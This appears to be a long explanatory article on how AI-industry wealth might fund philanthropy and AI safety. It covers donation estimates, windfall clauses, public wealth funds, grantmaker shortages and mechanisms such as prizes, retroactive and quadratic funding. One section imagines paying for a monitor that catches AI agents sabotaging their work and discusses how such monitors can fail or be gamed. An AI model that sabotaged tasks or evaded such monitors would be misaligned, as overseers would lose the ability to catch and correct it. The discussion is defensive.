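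| Pool | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, raised because the company's value had grown | $60 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion |

The employee figure is conservative. The older estimate was made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, so scaling it with the company's valuation would give $51 billion to $103 billion.

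Ransohoff then assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of the total each year, or $37 billion. American foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Donors get the tax deduction when they pay money in, and can decide later where it goes.) For the upper figure, Ransohoff supposed that both companies double in value and that worry about AI leads donors to spend 15% a year. That comes to $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds to about $100 billion.

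Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would increase that total by between 6% and 17%. Both figures assume donors find enough good projects to spend as much as they would like, and Ransohoff thinks actual spending may be well below that.

### After Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, so part of the estimate can be updated. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price, 80% of those shares are worth $112 billion. The founders own about a tenth of the company, less than Ransohoff assumed, but the company is worth much more than it was in May.

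The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when Ransohoff wrote, received 846.8 million shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

The employees' share is harder to work out. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, without saying how much comes from each source. The Fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledges for about 8%. That leaves around 7%, or $100 billion, for employees' pledged shares and Anthropic's matching shares. About half of employees take part.

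The total is now about $500 billion, counting the OpenAI Foundation at its May value. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $50 billion.

Little of this money is available yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Sataua found in the company's filing that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders also have not decided when they will give or to whom. The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion is based on a private valuation, since OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until next year.

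The total also moves with Anthropic's share price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and ended the week at $88.30. That drop cut the value of the founders' pledges from about $151 billion to about $119 billion. MarketWatch also warns that the price could fall when insiders become free to sell billions of shares. Donors and charities would be among the sellers, because they need cash to fund projects.

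Charities have had a bad experience with this kind of money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects with FTX money, which vanished when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Unlike FTX, which was a fraud, Anthropic has real revenue, but a charity that hires staff based on one company's share price takes a similar risk.

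### What rich people usually give

Many critics think 10% a year is too high. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in a July 2026 discussion that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year (Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*). Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly, who puts giving by the ultra-wealthy at about 1.2% of their assets.

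Allardice's figure compares giving with everything rich people own, and Reich's appears to do the same. Ransohoff's 10% applies only to money that is already in a charity or promised to one. If someone with $1 billion puts $200 million into a foundation that pays out $12 million a year, the payout is 1.2% of the fortune but 6% of the money in the foundation. Applying 1% to 1.5% to Ransohoff's $370 billion mixes up the two measures and gives only $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year.

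A fairer test uses a suitable rate for each pool. If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, as Berger suspects it eventually will, the 5% payout rule would apply to it. The rate at which rich people usually give should apply to the founders' whole stakes, worth about $140 billion. The employees' total wealth is not public, so the table applies that rate only to what they have pledged, and its estimate for them is probably too low.

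| Pool | Value | At 10% a year | At more usual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $22 billion | $11 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $11 billion | $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion |
| Employees' pledges and match | About $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $7 billion | Nothing, since no law makes it pay out |
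| Total | About $500 billion | $50 billion | About $14 billion |

So the total falls from $50 billion to about $14 billion. It would fall further, to about $4 billion, if the OpenAI Foundation kept spending at its current pace. The foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than half a per cent of its assets.

The low total may be too pessimistic, because people who have pledged 80% of their shares are not typical rich people. But to give away 10% of their pledges each year, the founders would have to give about 8% of their whole Anthropic stakes. Geneva Global cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who found almost no major billionaires other than MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had kept giving away 10% a year.

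The employees' money is the least predictable. Reich called donor-advised funds a scandal because no rule makes them pay out and the firms that run them earn fees on the money that stays in them. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% a year on average. At that rate, the employees' $100 billion would provide $20 billion a year, and the lower total would rise from $14 billion to about $33 billion. Reich answered that the industry does not publish figures for each fund. An average of 20% could mean that one of two equal funds pays out 40% and the other pays nothing.

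Donors might also spend more than 10% a year. Reich pointed out that someone who expects AI to end scarcity within ten years has little reason to save money for later. A donor who spent a fixed sum evenly over ten years would spend a tenth of it each year, which is Ransohoff's assumption. A donor who thought that only the next three years mattered would spend a third each year, or about $167 billion of $500 billion. Donors may not act on such beliefs, however. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that AI donors should feel more urgency than earlier ones, but that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

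Even the lower total, $14 billion a year, could greatly increase spending on AI safety. Much of the money will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare, but a tenth of it would be $1.4 billion, nearly three times the highest 2025 estimate of safety spending. Still, Ransohoff's upper figure for all causes is only a third of the roughly $300 billion that Jones's model would justify spending on AI risk in the United States alone. Berger compared a figure of $40 billion with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which were about as large, so a government can remove about as much in one year as donors from the whole AI industry might add.

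### Whose views the money would support

Some people in effective altruism worry that Anthropic's shareholders will donate mainly to work that fits the company's view of safety, which is that researchers can solve the technical problem of controlling AI while labs go on building more powerful models. The critics expect donors who believe this to fund technical research and neglect campaigns to pause AI or regulate it strictly. They also expect grant recipients to avoid criticising the companies whose shares fund their salaries.

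This could happen even if donors weren't cynical. People usually join a lab because they broadly agree with its approach, and they tend to fund work that makes sense to them. The donors' wealth also depends on the lab. The founders' and employees' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund total about $280 billion in Anthropic shares. If a strict new law cut Anthropic's value by 10%, charities, including any that had campaigned for the law, could expect to receive about $28 billion less.

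Giving away shares may not weaken the founders' influence over the company either. Sataua reports that a founder needs to keep only 2% of the shares they held at the IPO to retain a say in how the founders' special voting share is used. The same seven people could therefore be both the largest donors to AI safety and among the most powerful people at a lab that safety researchers should be watching.

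Current philanthropic funding for AI safety is not very independent. By one estimate, one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplied more than half of it in early 2025 through Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Thousands of employees deciding separately might support a wider range of views than one couple does. Individuals can also pay for lobbying, which private foundations generally cannot.

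Shares given to an established charity or to a family foundation count equally towards an 80% pledge, but the founder keeps more control with a foundation. An established charity has its own board, so the founder loses control of the shares, and the charity can sell them so that its funds no longer depend on Anthropic's share price. With a family foundation, the founder can appoint the directors and let the foundation hold the shares for decades.

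### How a windfall clause would work

Gifts depend on what donors decide after they become rich. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that companies commit to giving before anyone knows which of them will make a fortune. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, and particularly to reduce any harm AI had done.

The clause resembles an income tax with rising rates, but its brackets depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. One example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

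| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profits and keep more than $4.5 trillion. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company always keeps more when it earns more.

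No lab is close to owing anything yet. World output is around $120 trillion, so a company would have to make more than $120 billion a year in profit before the clause applied. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, it would make about $7 billion a year in operating profit, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. Even a company with $1.2 trillion in profit would owe only about $11 billion, because the 20% rate applies only to profit above that level.

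A windfall clause cannot pay for safety research before powerful AI arrives. Once the economy has changed, it could support people who lose their jobs or share the gains with countries that have no AI companies.

The delay also makes a clause cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company had a 1% chance of ever earning $5 trillion a year. They estimated that, if the profits came, the promise would cost about $65 billion in 2010 dollars after discounting for the long wait. Allowing for the 1% chance reduced the expected cost to about $650 million, only 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave away in 2015.

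Their legal argument depends on the same point. American directors have to act in their company's interests, but courts give them a lot of freedom over donations and judge a decision by what it looked likely to cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later made him more than $5 billion. But if a company's chance of a windfall rose from 1% to 30%, the expected cost of signing would be almost $20 billion, and shareholders would have more reason to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI may find signing easier to justify because they are public benefit corporations.

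### When would competing companies sign?

A windfall clause might make AI safer even before anyone pays any money under it. In the race model described earlier, teams cut corners because they mind losing, and e (enmity) measures how much they mind. If the winner has to give some of the prize to causes that everyone values, losing is less bad, so teams have less reason to cut corners.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this idea to the race model with two more numbers. The first, t, is the share of the prize that the winner must give away. The second, w, measures how much companies dislike giving it away. At w = 0, a company values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at w = 1 the donation seems as bad as a disaster. Companies then behave as if their enmity were

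e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × w)

If the winner has to give away everything, t is 1 and this equals zero. Winning is then worth no more than losing, so no company has a reason to skimp on precautions and the AI is completely safe. Each company gets 1 − w, whoever wins.

Whether companies would sign depends on how much they would get without a clause. The equations give these results when e is 0.5, the top capability µ is 2 and companies learn one another's capabilities once the race has begun:

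| | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without a clause | 23% | 45% |
| What each company can expect without a clause | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Companies gain by signing away the whole prize if w is below | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Companies generally have more to gain from signing a clause when the race is more dangerous. With two companies, signing is worthwhile if they dislike the donations somewhat less than they would dislike a rival's victory. With five, the race is so dangerous that they can expect little from it, so they gain from signing even if they dislike the donations more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised enmity or made the companies more evenly matched.

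Bova and colleagues also looked at companies that sign late, after learning who is ahead. These companies do not need to pledge the whole prize. For example, if the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause and w is 0.4, pledging 53% of the prize is enough to make complete safety its best choice, and its expected result rises from 0.6 to 0.79. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway would gain nothing by signing and would lose part of its prize. They conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon a clause they had signed early, although the eventual winner would want to weaken it.

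The clauses in these examples are far stronger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. If the winner gave away 10%, as in their $5 trillion example, the chance of disaster with two companies and w at 0.4 would fall only from 23% to 22%. A clause mild enough for companies to accept easily may barely slow a race.

The results also depend on every competitor signing, because the clause takes effect only if all of them do. This protects companies from binding themselves alone, but it also lets any one company block the clause for everyone by refusing to sign. In practice, companies in both the United States and China would have to sign. Another assumption of the model is that the winner will pay.

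### Could anyone enforce it?

A company could avoid paying without breaking the contract. Suppose a lab has revenue of $1 trillion and spends $950 billion on chips and data centres. If accounting rules let it deduct nearly all of that spending at once, it would report a profit of about $50 billion and owe nothing, even as it became the most powerful company in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close some such loopholes.

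A company that refused to pay would be a bigger problem. Someone would need the right to sue, so the contract would have to name a trust or other body to receive the money. The windfall clause would then depend on a court's ability to enforce its judgment against a company whose profits exceeded the tax revenue of most countries. Bova and colleagues note that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings.

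O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they favour a clause partly because it needs a few companies to agree rather than a political majority. A clause could also send money across borders, which national taxes seldom do. A company could ask for relief if the clause and new taxes together cost it too much.

No frontier lab is publicly known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose, but OpenAI abolished it in 2025. The closest current arrangement is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which could receive an extra 2% of shares each time the share price rises another 50%. From the offer price of $83, the first three milestones are $124.50, about $187 and about $280. The price must be above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, according to Token Runner's reading of the filing. At the first milestone, the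 extra 2% would be worth about $45 billion.

The Fund has one clear advantage over a windfall clause, because shares gain value as soon as investors expect large profits, even if the company never reports them. But Anthropic's board has discretion over new shares and is not bound to add any. The board also decides how the Fund spends its money until the board approves another arrangement. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more a statement of future intent than an immediate action.

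### Public wealth funds

A government could own part of the AI industry instead of relying on donations. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. The fund would invest in a handful of assets and could pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no shares. Sam Altman has also talked to Democratic and Republican lawmakers about giving the public equity in AI companies.

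Suppose the United States acquired a tenth of Anthropic and a tenth of OpenAI. At valuations of $1.5 trillion and $850 billion, the stakes would be worth $235 billion. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get about $28 a year. If both companies became ten times as valuable, each person would get about $280 a year. A public fund meant to replace wages would therefore need a much larger share of the economy than a tenth of two labs.

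The government would also have to get the shares. It could buy them, accept them as donations or in place of tax, or demand them in return for contracts and subsidies. Buying them at today's prices would mean raising $235 billion through borrowing or taxes, and forcing companies to give them up would require a law that the companies would probably fight. The shares may cost more later, but if the government buys early, taxpayers could lose money in a crash.

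Some governments already own shares in frontier labs through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Singapore's GIC and Qatar's investment authority invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Norway's fund holds shares in Google's parent company. These investments give some citizens a claim on AI profits, but mainly in countries that were already rich. Poor countries without oil income or savings to invest get nothing this way.

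### Who controls the capital

The choice between these schemes also affects how much power people have if their work is no longer needed. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each gives ordinary people over the machines and companies that produce the income.

| Arrangement | What people receive | How they can influence the owners | Who has to set it up |
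|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | Not at all | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | By voting for lawmakers who tax and regulate companies | A state |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by shares the state owns | Through the state, which also votes as a shareholder | A state |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | By voting as shareholders themselves | A state |
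| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that they own directly | By switching it off | A state |

Shares have an advantage over taxes when a company can move abroad. A government loses much of its power to tax a company that leaves, but its fund still owns the shares and receives any dividends. Kill switches are the most extreme form of control, and Trammell and Ho include them mainly to illustrate the principle. If robots did all the work, people who could turn some of them off would have power similar to that of striking workers. But building devices that could destroy important equipment would be very dangerous.

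Giving people more control does not always benefit them, since someone who receives shares may sell them too cheaply or invest the money badly. Trammell and Ho also doubt that people whose labour is not valuable must eventually lose their income. Rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people, and such payments could continue indefinitely if voters and taxpayers kept supporting them.

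Philanthropy gives people the least control. Rich owners might keep paying everyone else because each expects the others to punish anyone who stops, but a shock or a new deal among the owners could end the arrangement. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

Most forms of public ownership therefore need a state to create them, and they fail the tests of a separate institution. Taxpayers usually provide the assets, and ministers or officials usually choose the managers. A state that owns a large part of a lab also has a new reason to regulate it leniently, since a strict safety rule could reduce the income the state pays its citizens. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by giving the fund shares without votes or by separating its managers from regulators, but some conflict will remain because a finance minister will still notice the fund's losses.

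A company could set up something similar without a state by donating shares to a trust for the public. If the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund sold all its shares at the offer price and divided the $70 billion equally among Americans, each would receive a single payment of about $207. If it divided the money among everyone in the world, each person would receive less than $9. A private trust could pay more only if companies gave it far more shares, and it cannot force them to.

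## How to decide what gets funded

Donors may soon have billions of dollars a year for AI safety, but someone has to find worthwhile projects to fund, and the largest funders say they have too few people to do that. Economists and software developers have designed several ways of allocating money that rely less on grantmakers. All of them still need someone to provide the money and someone to define success, which is unusually hard to do in AI safety.

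### Too few people to give the money away

By a widely repeated estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving made the estimate in about twenty minutes in March 2026, with low confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised it to 70 to 90.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a mid-year digest, lists about 110 staff across eleven funders, including 70 at Coefficient Giving. The same funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, up from about $550 million in 2025, though the digest may count some money twice. That is about $16 million per staff member. Some of the staff are probably managers and support staff, and if only 30 to 60 people work directly on grants, the figure is $30 million to $60 million each.

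Reports of the shortage often add that three investigators at Coefficient Giving handled over $140 million in 2025. The figure comes from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), a recruitment post for the organisation's technical AI safety team. It covers only that team, and it was a forecast for the year because Mendel wrote the post in November. The team had tripled in size in a year, so it probably had fewer than three investigators for part of 2025. Its grants had risen from $40 million in 2024, and Mendel thought their quality had stayed about the same. If so, good projects had gone unfunded because the team had too few staff, although Mendel was judging the team's own work in a post meant to attract applicants.

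Grantmakers do more than score applications. The researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing power. A panel that only scored applications would have approved or refused the request, but Mendel encouraged a bigger plan. The conversations led to a $1 million grant and then to Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should.

Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new recruit at Coefficient Giving would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually waits another year. A commenter doubted this, naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

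Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other donors, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Staff also lacked the time to review every organisation's latest plans. That backlog supports the claim of a staff shortage, but hiring more people wouldn't get funding for projects that Coefficient considers too weak. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, also described a shortage of staff, but was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

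Small funders can have the opposite problem, with enough capacity to review applications but too little money to fund the good ones. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that one person read over 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million in total, but could fund only eight, with $132,000. Many of the rest also seemed worth funding.

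Large funders can also spend faster without hiring. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety in August, about as much as in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant so far gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation. One grant of that size takes far less staff time than 160 grants of $1 million, but a mistake costs far more. Coefficient still calls staff time its main constraint.

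Hiring is slow partly because good judgement is hard to teach or check. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient funds, grantmakers in this field mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants, and use cost-effectiveness calculations less than grantmakers in some other fields. A critic who commented on Mendel's post thought that grantmakers' understanding mattered more than how many there were, and that one recruit with a firm grasp of the hardest technical problems could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money.

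Hiring more staff at Coefficient would also leave most funding decisions with one organization, since it expected to provide over half of the $1.8 billion. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes an alternative in which donors delegate these decisions to independent evaluators, who receive 2% of the money entrusted to them. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. For example, donors giving $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project.

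Lightcone Commons is trying to fix free riding among donors. Investors want to buy into a good company early, but donors would rather let others pay for a good project and save their own money for something else. If two donors both want to fund a $400,000 project, splitting the cost works when they are honest, but either could still pretend not to care about the project and leave the other to pay the full amount.

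### Paying for effort or for results

An ordinary grant is push funding, because the funder chooses people and pays them in advance. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay whoever achieves a stated result. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, says pull funding works well when funders know what they need but not who can best provide it.

Suppose a treatment costs $500 million to develop. One company has a 60% chance of succeeding and another has a 10% chance, but the funder can't tell which is which. If it gives $500 million to one of them at random, the chance of success is 35%, so the funder pays about $1.4 billion per success on average. If it instead promises $1 billion for a working treatment, the stronger company goes ahead because it can expect to receive $600 million on average, while the weaker company can expect only $100 million and stays out. The funder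 then pays $1 billion per success.

A funder who already knew which company was stronger could give it a grant and pay about $830 million per success. Pull funding would cost more in that case because the company wants compensation for the risk. A good grantmaker is therefore worth a lot of money, and pull funding is mainly useful where good grantmakers are scarce.

| Method | When the money is due | Who decides what is worth paying for | Who supplies the money |
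|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | A grantmaker | Donors or a government |
| Prize or advance market commitment | After someone achieves a stated result | Whoever writes the specification, then a tester | Donors or governments |
| Retroactive funding | After work has proved useful | A judge or panel looking back | Donors or an organisation's reserves |
| Quadratic funding | After many people have made small gifts | The people who give | Small donors and a sponsor |
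| Dominant assurance contract | Once enough people have pledged | The people who pledge | The people who pledge, with an organiser covering any bonuses |

A prize can attract more spending than it costs. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004. That was good value for the sponsor but not necessarily for society, because much of the money went on duplicated work. A later prize for landing a robot on the Moon expired without a winner.

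### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier that meets a specification. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation launched it in 2009 with $1.5 billion.

The donors added $3.50 to the price of each early dose, bringing it to $7. In return, manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply poor countries and charge no more than $3.50 a dose once the subsidy ran out. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could earn $225 million in subsidies, enough to cover about 64 million of its 300 million doses. The subsidy helped pay for factories, and the price cap kept the vaccine affordable afterwards.

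By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to CGD. That comes to about $2,100 of subsidy per life saved, not counting what poor countries and their donors paid for the vaccines.

The dispute is about how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. Pneumococcal vaccines were already on sale in rich countries when it began, and donors could have bought them for poor countries without it. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK, large companies already earning a great deal from the vaccine elsewhere. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the commitment. But even if nine in ten of the children would have survived anyway, the subsidy would have cost about $21,000 per life saved, still far less than rich countries routinely spend to save one.

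The case is therefore good evidence that donors can use a commitment to expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but much weaker evidence that they can bring about an invention nobody yet knows how to make.

Governments also supplied $1.45 billion of the $1.5 billion, so the commitment does little to show that independent donors can manage without the state. Donors could pay a larger share of future commitments. The CGD article, whose author directs a group that designs such schemes, lists commitments worth $10 billion to $12 billion, including $3.5 billion for drugs that would work against many viruses. The group had never tried to raise that $3.5 billion because it seemed too much to ask for. Ransohoff's lower estimate is that AI donors will give $37 billion a year, about three times the cost of the whole list.

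Companies will invest only if they trust that the money will still be there years later. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent cited an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. After a fall that large, lab shares backing a $1 billion promise would be worth about $200 million.

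Donors can avoid this by selling the shares first and giving the cash to a trustee. The World Bank held the money for the pneumococcal commitment in trust. Only a few such commitments have followed in 17 years, which CGD attributes to their cost, the time needed to design them and the shortage of institutions able to run them. It therefore proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold funds, standardise contracts and arrange independent checks. A donor who chose pull funding to avoid hiring grantmakers would still need specialists to design and run the commitment.

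### What a specification for AI safety would need

A vaccine commitment can state which strains a vaccine must cover and how well it must protect infants, and regulators can check both in trials. A similar commitment in AI safety might pay for a monitor, a program that watches AI agents and flags attempts at sabotage. The specification could require the monitor to catch 95% of sabotage and wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest actions.

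A monitor could meet that specification and still be useless. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are sabotage. The monitor would catch nine or ten of them but raise about 10,000 false alarms, so staff would have to check roughly a thousand honest actions for each act of sabotage. To bring false alarms down to about ten a day, the specification would have to let the monitor flag only one in 100,000 honest actions.

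The sponsor would also have to stop developers from building a monitor that worked only in the test. Testers have to plant examples of sabotage, and real sabotage may look different. An independent laboratory could keep its test cases secret and pay outsiders to invent new ones. A monitor that worked on this year's models might also fail on next year's, so the sponsor should pay in instalments for as long as the monitor kept passing new tests. AI models passed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test much sooner than its designers expected, which suggests that a fixed specification could go out of date before anyone met it.

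Some other goals are specific enough that a sponsor could pay for results, such as a data centre that keeps out a hired team of expert attackers for six months, or a way to check that a foreign data centre is complying with a treaty. But there is no agreed test for whether a model much more capable than its testers has the goals its developers intended, so a promise to pay $10 billion for "solving alignment" would probably end in a dispute over whether anyone had done so.

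Relying too much on measurable goals could also draw researchers away from the most important problems. The worst failures may be ones that nobody can yet reproduce in a test. If funders paid only for test results, few researchers would study those failures, and many would work on improving scores that had little to do with safety.

Sponsors have mostly avoided the problem by asking experts to choose winners. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered prizes of up to $100,000 for research proposals on two problems, corrigibility and models that learn the wrong goal in training. The organisers warned that they would award the largest sums only for exceptional entries, and they gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 from 118 entries. The contest was open to people without experience in AI safety, so it may have reached some people grantmakers would have missed. But expert judges still had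 to read and compare the proposals, which is much of what grantmakers do.

### Paying for work that has already proved useful

Retroactive funding removes the need for a specification. The funder waits until researchers have finished their work, then rewards whatever proved valuable. This should make judging easier, since people usually agree more readily on what helped than on what will help.

Researchers need income before the reward is paid. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by letting investors pay for the work and collect the reward later. Investors bear the risk, and funders pay only for projects that succeed. Suppose ten projects cost $50,000 each, nobody can tell which will succeed, and a funder will later pay $600,000 for the one that does. An investor who buys all ten certificates spends $500,000 and makes a $100,000 profit.

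The investor has to believe that the funder will still have the money and will recognise the right project. If the investor sees only a 50% chance of payment, the certificates are worth $300,000, so nobody will pay $500,000 for them. The Belfer Center's *Fostering a Digital Commons* explains that Hypercerts, a standard format for such certificates, makes claims of impact easier to record and trade, but the claims are still hard to evaluate.

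The largest trial has been in cryptocurrency. Optimism, a network for processing transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, rewards software and educational work that has helped its users. It gave $1 million to 58 projects in its first round, in 2021. In its third, which ended in January 2024, it divided 30 million of its own tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time, among 501 projects. Voters had more than 600 applications to compare, far more than most could study carefully. In the next round, voters chose measures of how much people used each project, and Optimism calculated the rewards from those measures.

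Optimism could supply the pool because it had tokens to give away and gained from a busier network. It could also measure usefulness by counting transactions. AI safety has no comparable measure, because disasters that were prevented can't be counted.

Trials outside cryptocurrency have been much smaller. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander set aside $20,000 to reward forecasting projects through certificates on Manifund, an online funding platform. Manifund now also relies on "regrantors", people who decide for themselves how to spend part of a donor's money. It made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million, or $26,000 on average. Regranting lets more people make funding decisions, and it does not require investors to predict what a future judge will like.

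AI safety has a small example of purely retroactive prizes. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised more than $100,000 in awards for the year, with no application needed. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) described the first two rounds, which gave $75,000 to about two dozen researchers, including $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for work on designing goals that allow correction. Harms, who runs the fund, chose every winner and admitted that the awards were more ad hoc than intended.

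Most of this work was probably under way or finished before anyone knew about the prizes, so the prizes can't have done much to cause it. They will encourage new work only if researchers expect more prizes to follow. Harms hopes to make them regular, predictable and large, which would require a donor to commit money for years. A researcher who needs $100,000 to live and work for a year can't plan around a small chance of winning $14,000.

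### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding leaves the choice of projects to many small donors. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, developed it with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. A sponsor provides a matching pool, the public gives to whichever projects it likes, and a formula sets each project's total:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first person's gift, and n is the number of people who give. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project receives $10,000. The donors supply $100 of this and the matching pool the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives $100, with no match. The sponsor's money therefore goes mainly to projects with many supporters.

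The formula is meant to remove free riding. When one person gives another dollar, the project's total rises by about √total ÷ √c, where c is that person's gift. In the group of 100, this is about $100. Someone who cares only about their own benefit keeps giving until the funding added by their next dollar is worth $1 to them. One more dollar of total funding is then worth √c ÷ √total to them. These values add up to $1 across all donors, because the square roots of the gifts add up to the square root of the total. One more dollar of funding therefore gives the donors $1 of combined benefit, which is Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good.

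The proof holds only if the pool is large enough to pay every match in full. If the sponsor has only $990 for the project with 100 donors, the project receives $1,090 instead of $10,000, and the incentive to give is much weaker. The proof also doesn't account for what else the sponsor could have done with the money, and it assumes that donors act separately and know what a project is worth to them.

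Cheating is easy if the sponsor can't tell who the donors are. Someone with $100 can set up 100 fake accounts, give $1 from each and collect $10,000 for their own project. Checking identities would stop that but not collusion. A project's owner could pay 100 real people $2 each to donate $1 and keep the other dollar. The owner would spend $200, and the project would still receive $10,000.

A Belfer Center article co-written by a founder of Gitcoin, the main quadratic funding platform, describes Gitcoin's rounds as a testing ground for defences against fake identities and bribery. Some newer formulas reduce the match when donors belong to the same social groups. This makes collusion less profitable, but it also penalises honest communities whose members like the same projects.

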